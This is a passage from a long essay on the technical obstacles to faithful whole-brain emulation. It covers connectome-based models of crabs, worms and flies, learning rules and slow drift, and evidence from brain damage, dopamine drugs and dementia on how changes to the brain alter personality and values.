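Recordings of normal activity, however long, would not distinguish the circuits, because that activity depends only on a − b. Silencing B once would distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues want modellers to have data from experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, because passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters. Nobody can yet do such experiments neuron by neuron across a human brain.

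### One rhythm from many circuits

For more than 20 years, Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has studied a real circuit of this kind, the pyloric network. This small group of neurons in the stomach nervous system of crabs and lobsters fires in a regular three-part rhythm.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, used five or six versions of each neuron, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of a cycle and of each neuron's burst. Of the model circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' normal range on all 15 features. In these circuits, six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the seventh was almost always weak.

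Some of the circuits had identical synapses but produced very different rhythms because their neurons differed. So even a scan that measured the strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict the rhythm. A later model of the same network, in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, indicates that the neurons' own properties affect the rhythm more than the synapses do. This is a problem for emulation because a connectome describes synapses.

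A model can have many solutions that no animal uses. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real animals vary. Measurements in crabs partly address this objection. Marder reports that individual parameters differ two- to six-fold between animals whose rhythms look normal at ordinary temperatures.

Heating the neurons reveals the hidden differences. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) warmed the neurons that set the crab's rhythm from 7°C to 31°C. The neurons behaved predictably up to about 23°C. Above that, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped.

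*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020) found a similar pattern in 36 models that all kept a normal rhythm between 10°C and 25°C. At higher temperatures, some went silent and others fired irregularly. Removing one potassium current from one model severely disrupted its rhythm at 10°C but left it almost normal at 25°C. In another model, removing a different potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C.

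An emulation need not be exposed to heat, but it could face severe stress, simulated drugs or a very strange environment. A model that matched the original person on ordinary days might react differently from them to any of these, which would be a silent failure. This is expected unless modellers fit and test the emulation under many conditions. Prinz and colleagues similarly say that requiring their circuits to work under a variety of neuromodulators could rule out many of the 452,516 circuits.

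### Why the worm remains unsolved

The worm *C. elegans* is the longest-running test of whether a wiring diagram is enough to work out how neurons behave, but decades of work on its roughly 300 neurons have not yet produced a faithful emulation.

Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head. In 113 animals, they used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched the others for changes in calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%) showed a reliable response. Many pairs joined by a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

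Randi and colleagues compared these results with a model that used the connectome's synapse counts and estimated from gene expression which connections were excitatory. Across all pairs, the model's predictions of response size had an R² below zero, so guessing the average response would have been more accurate. They then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the measurements. Agreement improved but was still poor, so better values for the known synapses would not have been enough.

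Some of the missing influence travels outside synapses, through neuropeptides that neurons release and that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or vanished, and signals throughout the head matched the wiring somewhat better. The experiments identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some in less than a second.

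These results may exaggerate the problem for human brains. The worms were immobile during recording, and their added genes made them sluggish even when free to move. The model's timing assumptions could also be wrong. Randi and colleagues point out that neuropeptides may work more slowly or over shorter relative distances in a large brain than in a worm. But the mammalian cortex contains neuropeptides and their receptors, so a human project could not safely ignore them.

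Adding measurements of activity helps. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from their measured signals than from its anatomy. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Other models reproduce particular behaviours such as crawling. But the worm has been hard to emulate even though its brain is small and completely mapped, and existing projects have already been found to miss signals outside the synapses.

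### How far wiring alone can go

The best evidence on the other side comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons with the integrate-and-fire equation. They took the wiring from FlyWire and used software predictions of which neurons were inhibitory. They gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and other electrical properties, taken from earlier work. The only number they were free to adjust was the strength assigned to every synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses signal it at once.

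When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. Another group of taste neurons was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that activating it would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments on live flies confirmed both parts.

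In another test, the model also correctly predicted that one set of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna would activate a grooming neuron and another would not, even though both connect to it directly, with 103 and 78 synapses. Counting synapses between pairs of neurons would not have predicted this difference, which probably comes from inhibition elsewhere in the circuit.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, and 91% were consistent with experiments. This figure overstates the model's skill because many of the predictions were that nothing would happen. In one screen of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its mouthpart. Ten of them did, as did four of the other 95. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but predicting "no response" for every type would have been right about 92, or 87%. Outside this screen, the model was right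 84% of the time, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

In the model by Shiu and colleagues, all neurons are silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless other input is present. For this reason, the model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would have no effect on feeding. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, probably because Usnea uses neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

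Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases, because they are short reactions with well-defined inputs and outputs, and because most of the tests checked only whether a neuron mattered. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends this work to a map that includes the fly's nerve cord, again without training. None of these results show that wiring alone could reproduce the differences between individual flies, let alone between individual people.

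### How much recording would close the gap

If wiring is not quite enough to work out how neurons behave, recordings from some of the neurons might provide the missing information. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, the "teacher" represented a brain, and the "student" had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the others.

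Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning how many independent patterns are needed to describe it, and not on the network's size. If the activity of 10,000 neurons all rises and falls together, it has one dimension, and recording one neuron is enough to predict the others. Without the connectome, the predictions failed no matter how well the student network matched the recorded neurons.

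This is encouraging, because modern probes can record several thousand neurons at once, and a human project could never record all 86 billion. But the student and teacher followed the same equations, whereas a model of a brain will always leave something out. No one knows the dimensionality of a whole human brain's activity, either. A patient in a hospital bed for a week would show only some of the patterns that occur when the same person is grieving, falling in love or running a company.

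### Filling gaps with machine learning

Gap-filling means using machine learning to set the values in a model that nobody has measured. Modellers keep the known wiring fixed and leave the unknown values adjustable. They run the model and measure how far its output is from a target, such as recorded activity or correct performance on a task. Software then calculates how a small change in each unknown value would affect that distance, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process many times.

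The method can work well. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, a model with the correct wiring but random values for the other parameters predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but not which direction of movement they preferred. After training on a visual task, it predicted both. Training on the task was not enough by itself, since models given only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual neurons, performed poorly.

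In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex on recordings of responses to moving stripes. Training took about six and a half hours on a single graphics chip. The model then generalised to natural scenes and to contrast levels that were not in its training data.

Some critics of whole brain emulation research argue that gap-filling mixes non-human parts into the copy. A circuit can do a job in many ways, only a few of which match how a human brain does it, so training that rewards a model for working will tend to find some other way. The model becomes more capable but not necessarily more human, which weakens the main reason for trusting an emulation. The critics imagine a model that acts like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules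 do something that human neurons would not.

The 30 seconds is only an illustration, but a slow chemical signal in the real brain could cause such a delay. Suppose the signal builds up with a time constant of ten minutes. It reaches about 5% of its final level after 30 seconds and 95% after half an hour. A model that left it out could match every 30-second recording almost perfectly, so training on those recordings would do little to correct the omission. Learning is even harder to constrain with such recordings because it can take place over days or years.

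Realistic components do not prevent the problem. *Jaxley*, a 2025 paper on software for training detailed neuron models, describes a network of 64 cells whose shapes came from real neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Training adjusted 55,000 channel conductances and 51,000 synaptic strengths until the network could recognise handwritten digits, a task those neurons do not perform in an animal's brain.

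There is also some evidence that a model that matches recordings may still predict poorly under new conditions. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, fitted networks to recordings of activity and tested them on disturbances absent from the training data. Generic networks predicted the effects poorly, while networks with more biological constraints did better. This supports the critics' worry, but also suggests a partial solution, which is to fix as much of the model as possible from measurements and keep some disturbances back for testing.

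How much training could make the emulation differ from the original person depends on the training target. Training on recordings from the person's own brain makes the model more like that person. Training on recordings from other people makes it more like an average of them, and rewarding it for useful work need not make it more like any human. A commercial project would have plenty of data on useful work and very little from the person's own brain. An emulation with many gaps filled in by training could plausibly act like the original in a short conversation but become noticeably different over hours or days. Nobody has built a model good enough to measure how fast this would happen.

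### How much detail is necessary

The critics may overestimate how much detail must be added to the wiring. A brain warms slightly during exercise, which changes the behaviour of every ion channel in it, but the person remains the same person. Whatever makes people who they are must survive many small physical changes, so an emulation might not need to reproduce every molecule. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that detail below some level doesn't matter.

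The crab and lobster results partly support this view. If hundreds of thousands of parameter sets give a normal rhythm, modellers might need to find only one of them. But 97.8% of the combinations that Prinz and colleagues tried did not produce one, and Alonso and Marder found it virtually impossible to find heat-resistant circuits by choosing values at random. In a living animal, an unusual value for one channel can be harmless because other channels compensate for it. A model that takes each value separately from a table of averages would lose that compensation.

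Coarse models can beat detailed ones at some tasks. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* (2026) compressed the wiring of cortical neurons into a map that discarded most of the fine detail. A simple model based on this map explained 68% of the variation in how similar the neurons' activity was, compared with 56% for comparable models that used the full connectome. However, predicting which neurons behave alike is much easier than predicting what a particular neuron will do next.

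Fine detail may matter more for some functions than others. In a model of a fly larva's brain, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) attributes the overall size of the response mainly to the number and strength of neurons' connections. The exact wiring determines where inputs go and how activity is organised in the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning and memory. If human brains are similar, a rough model could be awake and responsive but get the original person's memories wrong.

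Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out which details a faithful model needs by starting with small animals and collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individuals. Such datasets are still extremely rare. If leaving a type of molecule out of models of worms, zebrafish larvae and flies made no difference, there would be some reason to leave it out of a human model too, although a molecule with no effect on a fly's feeding could still affect a person's mood.

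The possibility that no practical level of detail is enough remains speculative. A more ordinary risk, expected unless prevented, is that a project will choose its level of detail based on what its microscopes can resolve and its computers can run, before anyone knows how much detail an emulation needs.

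## Learning and memory over days and years

A model could have the right strength for every connection on the day of the scan and still be badly wrong a month later. Brains change as they run, so an emulation also needs rules for how its connections change. Neuroscientists know much less about these rules than about the signals that pass between neurons, and they know least about the slowest changes.

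| Timescale | What changes | How well models capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well, if the modeller has the right values for each cell |
| Up to a few seconds | Short-term plasticity: a synapse that has just been busy becomes briefly weaker or stronger | Fairly well; simple models fit recordings |
| Hours or longer | Long-term plasticity: the strength of a synapse changes lastingly | Partly; models fit laboratory experiments but may not hold in a living brain |
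| Days to weeks | Structural plasticity: synapses form and disappear | Poorly; nobody can predict exactly where or when |

In a common model of short-term plasticity, spikes use up a synapse's stock of resources, which then recovers. The effects of a quick burst of four spikes typically fade within a few hundred milliseconds, too soon to store a memory (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017, *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*). Long-term changes can begin within seconds and, under the right conditions, become more stable after about an hour.

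*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the slowest changes. A synapse's size, its neighbours and neural activity all affect its chances of survival. But some synapses appear and disappear even when experimenters block all activity, and for now modellers have to treat their appearance and loss as partly random.

### The frozen emulation

Many brain models include only the first two rows of the table. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware for a human emulation from two reference models, but neither model has long-term plasticity, so neither could form lasting memories. Modelers leave it out less because of the computing power it needs than because it is hard to know which rules to program. By one rough calculation, long-term plasticity would only about double the computation and memory that a detailed model needs.

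A frozen emulation could seem normal for a minute or so. It could talk, solve a short puzzle and describe its childhood, because the connections that support its language and old memories would be intact. If a tester said her name was Ruth, the emulation could use the name as long as some of its neurons kept firing in a pattern that represented it. Once its attention moved elsewhere, the pattern would fade without leaving a lasting memory. If Ruth came back half an hour later, the emulation would not recognize her.

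This resembles severe amnesia, except that people with severe amnesia can often still learn new physical skills. A frozen emulation could not even learn to control a body with slightly longer arms than its old one.

Frozen models are already common, and the first human emulations may well be frozen too. Asking the emulation about something that happened an hour ago would easily reveal the fault. A short public demonstration would not, and software that fed the emulation a transcript of its earlier conversations could hide the fault for longer. The emulation would then know about yesterday only from the transcript, without remembering it.

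### Rules that change with the conditions

Most models of long-term plasticity have the form

dw/dt = G(w, x, y)

where w is the strength of a synapse, x is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal and y is the activity of the neuron that receives it. G is the plasticity rule. In the simplest version, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, w grows in proportion to x × y, so neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. A well-known refinement, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sender fires shortly before the receiver and weakens it if the order is reversed.

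Experimenters worked out the timing rule mostly in slices of brain tissue and in cultured cells, which they usually kept in fluid with more calcium than a living brain contains. This matters because the amount of calcium that enters a neuron helps determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Inglebert and Debanne, 2021) describes experiments on one type of connection in the rodent hippocampus. With 3 millimoles of calcium per litre, the classic rule appeared. With 1.8, the synapse weakened whichever neuron fired first, and with 1.3 it did not change. The natural level in young rodents is between 1.3 and 1.8. The classic rule came back at natural levels when the experimenters paired the spikes more rapidly or made the receiving neuron fire several times.

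An emulation that used the rule measured at 3 millimoles of calcium would therefore learn from events that would leave the real brain unchanged. Activating one type of dopamine receptor can also turn weakening into strengthening at the same hippocampal connection. *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity* (2020) finds that in a model, the exact timing of spikes matters much less when they arrive irregularly, as they do in a living brain. *Cerebellar learning using perturbations* (2018) predicts rules for one type of cerebellar synapse that are nearly opposite to the accepted ones.

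Modellers can try to correct for the artificial conditions of most plasticity experiments. Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues built a model that tracks calcium directly (*A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression*, 2022). It predicts that at natural calcium levels, synapses change less and need faster stimulation to change, but almost no experiments have been done under those conditions to test this. A human emulation will therefore probably have the wrong plasticity rules unless somebody measures plasticity under much more natural conditions than most experiments have used.

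### Seeing each synapse only once

It would be better to watch the synapses of a living brain change over several weeks, but scanning destroys the tissue, so it shows each synapse only once. Fauth and colleagues write that researchers must choose between imaging a whole network once and imaging a small part of it repeatedly. In a living animal, researchers can follow the dendritic spines of a few neurons for days, but they usually can't see which neurons form synapses with those spines.

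Researchers could instead train many animals the same way and scan them at different times afterwards. This would show how the average animal changes, but not what happened to any particular synapse, because one animal's synapses have no exact counterparts in another's.

Modellers could use a single scan to estimate which connections were likely to last, because large spines tend to have strong synapses and to survive longer than small ones. They can also let a simulated network grow under a proposed rule and compare the result with a real connectome. Fauth and colleagues describe several successes of this kind. Some models strengthen connections between neurons that are active together, while in others neurons gain or lose synapses to keep their own activity steady. Both kinds of rule reproduce features of real cortical wiring, so the comparison can rule out bad rules without identifying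 the right one.

### Cultured neurons and simulated molecules

Two proposals would collect the missing data on a large scale. In the first, technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, chemically fix them after a chosen delay and measure the molecules inside. Fixing kills the cells, so each culture could be measured at only one moment, and comparing the molecules after an hour and after a day would take two cultures. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and more funding would not shorten that time.

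The second proposal would simulate individual molecules instead of cells. One simulation of a single chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine took about 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds. Covering minutes or hours, with more of the relevant chemistry, would take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing.

| Number of measurements | Cultured neurons | Molecular simulation |
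|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30–100, excluding equipment | $20,000–$2 million |
| 10,000 | About $5 million | $200 million–$20 billion |
| 1 million | About $100 million | $20 billion–$2 trillion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion | Not estimated |

The comparison is a little unfair to simulation, which records every molecule at every moment and so might need 10 to 100 times fewer runs. Better algorithms could also greatly reduce the computation it needs. But nobody knows how many measurements either method would need. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fixed rule, but 100 million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on what neighbouring cells are doing.

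There is some reason to expect the second case. Fauth and colleagues list nearby synapses, astrocytes, and microglia (the brain's immune cells) among the influences on whether a synapse survives. A neuron in a dish or a lone simulated spine would lack many of these. Both methods are also better suited to studying changes over minutes and hours than growth and pruning over weeks.

A project might have to do most of this work only once, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in their plasticity rules. Genetic differences do affect how people learn, though.

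### How small errors build up

Suppose that a slightly wrong rule makes every excitatory connection 0.1% stronger each day than it should be. After a week the connections are 0.7% too strong, which testers would probably not notice. After a year they are 44% too strong, and after 1,000 days the error has multiplied to

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

times the correct strength.

The error grows this much because it always goes in the same direction. If each connection were instead equally likely to become 0.1% too strong or too weak each day, the typical error after 1,000 days would be only about

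0.1% × √1000 ≈ 3%.

A consistent bias can do damage well before the 1,000 days have passed, because excitation and inhibition often nearly cancel. In one of the previous section's small circuits, excitation of strength 5 and inhibition of strength 4 made neuron C fire at (5 − 4) × s. If only the excitation grew by 0.1% a day, its strength would reach 5.5 after about 95 days, and C would fire at (5.5 − 4) × s, which is 50% too fast.

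### What keeps real brains stable

Real brains have several ways to resist this kind of drift. One is synaptic scaling, in which a neuron that has been firing too much or too little multiplies the strength of all its inputs by the same factor. Zenke and Gerstner describe cultured neurons that normally fired about five times a second. When a chemical change altered that rate, the neurons returned to it over the next 24 hours.

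Even weak scaling would control the bias in the example. Suppose that each day scaling removes a tenth of whatever error has built up. The error E stops growing when

E = 0.9 × (E + 0.1%),

which gives E = 0.9%. The connections would stay less than 1% too strong indefinitely.

However, scaling does not correct errors in the relative strengths of a neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron has two groups of inputs that start out equally strong, and the bias affects only the first. After 1,000 days, the first group is 2.7 times as strong as the second. Scaling brings the total back to normal but does not change the ratio, so the first group now supplies 73% of the input and the second 27%. A memory or habit that depended on the second group has lost almost half of its influence, but the neuron's average firing rate is normal and would not reveal the failure.

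An emulation with long-term plasticity would almost certainly have some stabiliser, because without one its builders would probably get runaway activity. Under Hebb's rule, active neurons strengthen their connections, which makes them more active and strengthens the connections further. *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector* (Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner, 2013) found that simulated networks stayed stable only if the stabiliser responded to changes in firing within seconds to minutes. Known forms of synaptic scaling take hours or days. Zenke and Gerstner concede that the required response time could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but scaling would still be too slow. They conclude that brains must also have faster stabilisers, possibly including one that weakens a neuron's other synapses when it fires very rapidly.

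The choice of plasticity rule also matters. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues added the calcium-based rule of Chindemi and colleagues to a model of 211,712 neurons in the rat cortex (*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, 2025). Firing rates remained stable without any added stabiliser, and most of the changes in synaptic strength happened in the first minute or two. A standard rule based on spike timing, applied to the same spikes, kept changing the synapses at the same rate throughout.

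This is good evidence that a realistic rule can prevent a quick runaway, but the simulation by Ecker and colleagues covered only ten minutes of brain time. A bias of 0.1% a day would amount to 0.0007% in ten minutes, so it would be undetectable in a run of that length.

Modellers who can't find the brain's own fast stabilisers will probably use a substitute, such as software that resets the total strength of each neuron's inputs every second. This would prevent seizures, but it might also weaken old memories whenever the emulation learned something new. Runaway activity has occurred in simulated networks, and testers would notice it quickly. The relative strengths of the inputs will probably become distorted slowly unless somebody designs the software to prevent it. The emulation could plausibly suffer a serious loss of memories or habits within a few years.

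Old memories also have to survive the constant replacement of synapses. If 1% of the synapses behind a memory disappeared each week (an invented figure) and nothing restored them, about 59% would be left after a year and 0.5% after ten years. Fauth and colleagues discuss several ways brains might avoid this. Some synapses may be permanent. Two neurons may keep a steady overall connection while the individual synapses between them come and go, or a group of neurons may hold a memory as long as enough connections remain somewhere in the group. Sleep probably helps, because the brain replays recent activity and strengthens the connections involved. An emulation that modelled the loss of synapses accurately but left out replay could plausibly forget much faster than the original person would have.

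### Harmless and faulty divergence

Noise alone would make two faithful copies diverge, and different experiences would drive them further apart. If one spends a year learning Portuguese and the other arguing with its family, they will end up with different synapses, memories and moods. Each may still be developing as the original person would have in that copy's circumstances.

The neurons that represent a memory in a living animal can gradually change while the memory stays much the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A tester who compared an emulation's activity with recordings made years earlier could therefore find large differences even if the emulation was working properly.

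Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows differences no larger than the brain's own noise would produce. It works best for short experiments that researchers can repeat, and they cannot repeat a year of a person's life. One of the most advanced benchmarks that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, for larval zebrafish, tests predictions of only 30 seconds of activity.

Several copies of the same emulation could provide some of the missing evidence. Suppose ten copies spend a year in ten different occupations. Harmless changes should vary with each copy's experiences, whereas a biased plasticity rule would tend to change all the copies in the same way. If each copy were equally likely to become more or less forgetful, independently of the others, the chance of all ten changing in the same direction would be only 1 in 512.

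This would still not prove that the plasticity rules were wrong. All ten copies would have spent the year as software, which might be stressful or monotonous enough to affect memory. The original person might also have become more forgetful with age. An error in the simulated brain chemistry could also shift every copy's character in the same direction. Testers would need to compare the copies with living people of a similar age over the same period.

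A faulty learning rule is much harder to detect when there is only one copy. Almost any gradual change could be explained without a fault, especially in someone who has recently died and woken up as an emulation. Friends and testers could plausibly mistake the fault's effects for ordinary personal change, letting it continue for years.

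## Damage to personality and values

People are most likely to mistake a fault for ordinary personal change if the emulation can still think clearly. Neurologists have long known that brain damage can change someone's character while leaving their intelligence intact. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron bar passing through the front of his head in 1848. His doctor wrote that friends found him "no longer Gage". The evidence about Gage is thin, but researchers have since studied similar changes in many other patients.

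These patients are relevant because an emulation's emotions and motivation are especially likely to be wrong. Both depend heavily on receptors, deep brain regions and thin axons, which are among the hardest parts of a brain to preserve and scan accurately.

### Moral judgement after prefrontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, helps generate emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. People with damage there often score normally on intelligence tests. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) describes six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. When given moral dilemmas, the patients endorsed doing something emotionally repellent to one person, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley, unusually often when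 it was the only way to help several others.

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage usually give normal answers to moral questions such as whether to cheat on taxes, so they have not simply forgotten right and wrong. Their answers differ from other people's mainly when a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. They also tend to judge an act by its outcome and give too little weight to intentions.

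A missing emotional reaction may explain the difference. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment that measured how much people sweated while considering these dilemmas. Healthy people who sweated more were less likely to endorse the harm. The patients endorsed it without first showing this reaction.

An emulation could plausibly end up in the same state if its emotional circuits sent too weak a signal to its ventromedial cortex. It would know that murder is wrong and could explain why, but it would be less reluctant to hurt someone when that seemed useful. Its answers to moral dilemmas would differ from the original person's, though they would not necessarily be worse, since many philosophers would also sacrifice one person to save five.

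The dilemmas are hypothetical, so nobody knows what the patients would really do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* also points out that these patients behave differently when real money is involved. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion instead of too little.

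Damage elsewhere can have the opposite effect on moral judgement. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to help several, and they reacted more strongly while deciding. An emulation with faults in both regions might therefore give ordinary answers to trolley problems because the faults offset each other, and then behave strangely in a situation where they don't.

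The age at which damage occurs also matters. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the ventromedial region and its neighbours before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. One possible reason age matters is that adults have already learned how to treat other people and can partly rely on habit. An adult's emulation would start with those habits too, but might lose them over decades of learning with faulty emotional circuits.

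### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating. These cases are the closest human parallel to an emulation with one chemical system set at the wrong strength, because the drug acts on receptors in many parts of the brain without cutting any connections between neurons.

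NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* describes a study in which researchers interviewed 3,090 patients selected at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada. A drug manufacturer supported the work. The researchers found at least one impulse control disorder in 13.6% of all patients, 17.1% of those on agonists, and 6.9% of those not on them. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they gave a disorder to about one in ten of the patients taking them.

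*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same gap in Luxembourg, where the disorders affected 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 others. Over two years, the disorders became more common among those on agonists. Neither study was randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the drugs are probably a cause. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 people without Parkinson's, found that the risk rose with the dose. Doctors have also seen these disorders in people who take agonists for restless legs and don't have Parkinson's.

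Estimates of how common the disorders are vary more than tenfold. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, found them in 9 of 217 patients (4%), after specialists interviewed everyone who seemed to have one. In southern Brazil, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* reports symptoms in 42 of 90 patients (47%), using a screening questionnaire. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, reports about 45%, but it also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication. True rates may differ between countries, but much of the variation probably comes from what researchers counted and how they asked. Findings about personality changes in an emulation would depend on the same choices.

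One theory is that agonists cause gambling by interfering with learning from losses. Dopamine neurons fire more when something turns out better than expected and less when it turns out worse. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors even when the neurons fire less, so a loss may have too little effect.

Suppose that a bet wins £10 40% of the time and loses £10 60% of the time, so that on average it loses £2. Let V be the value that a regular gambler has learned to expect from it. After a win, V moves towards +10 at a learning rate a, and after a loss it moves towards −10 at a rate b. V settles where the two movements balance:

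0.4 × a × (10 − V) = 0.6 × b × (10 + V)

If a and b are equal, V is −2, which is correct. If b is half of a, V is about +1.4, and a losing bet feels worth making. The gambler could still calculate that the bet loses money.

A modeller could produce the same result by making the emulation's response to dips in dopamine half as strong as it should be. The emulation would do well in a probability exam, but experience would make it reckless. If it ran a company or an army, its bets could affect many other people.

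Most people on agonists don't develop a disorder, so a chemical system set at the wrong strength does not always change how someone behaves. In the Spanish study, people who developed a disorder were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or an impulse-control disorder before they became ill. The same error might therefore severely harm some emulated people without affecting others, and a project that tested its methods on a cautious volunteer could miss it.

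### Frontotemporal dementia

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and usually affects people's conduct before it does much harm to their memory. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of 236,360 people with dementia or related diseases. On average across the studies, 52.8% of patients with the behavioural variant showed criminal behaviour, compared with 12.3% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

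The first figure comes from only 339 patients. The offences counted as criminal ranged from homicide to traffic violations and urinating in public, and most were minor. Still, most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia who offended had no criminal record before the disease.

*Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* covers 220 Swedish patients whose brains pathologists examined after death, which avoids the risk of a wrong diagnosis. According to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, 42% of those with frontotemporal dementia and 14.9% of those with Alzheimer's had shown criminal behaviour. The behaviour was also more likely to recur in frontotemporal dementia (82% against 53.3%).

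Both diseases kill brain tissue, so the contrast suggests that conduct depends more on the kind of damage than on whether there is any. An emulation with poor self-control and an excellent memory may therefore be more dangerous than one that keeps forgetting names.

Findings in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia are also linked to those in the prefrontal patients. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with the condition gave more utilitarian answers even to "low-conflict" dilemmas, in which healthy people mostly agree that the harm is wrong. Within this group, such answers were associated with grey matter volume in ventromedial areas.

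The disease spreads, so it is more like a biased learning rule that slowly distorts an emulation than a fault present from the first day. Schroeter and colleagues cite a Finnish register study of about 90,000 people in which offending could begin four years before diagnosis. A change in character can therefore go on for years before a doctor identifies the cause, even if the patient's relatives have noticed something is wrong.

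### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send rapid electrical pulses into a small region of the brain. For Parkinson's disease, the target is often the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement but also connects to circuits for emotion and motivation. Some patients have become manic, impulsive or apathetic after the operation.

In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's. Stimulation allowed him to move again but also made him manic, and his doctors couldn't find a setting that restored his movement without causing mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but judged competent to decide. He chose to have it switched on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

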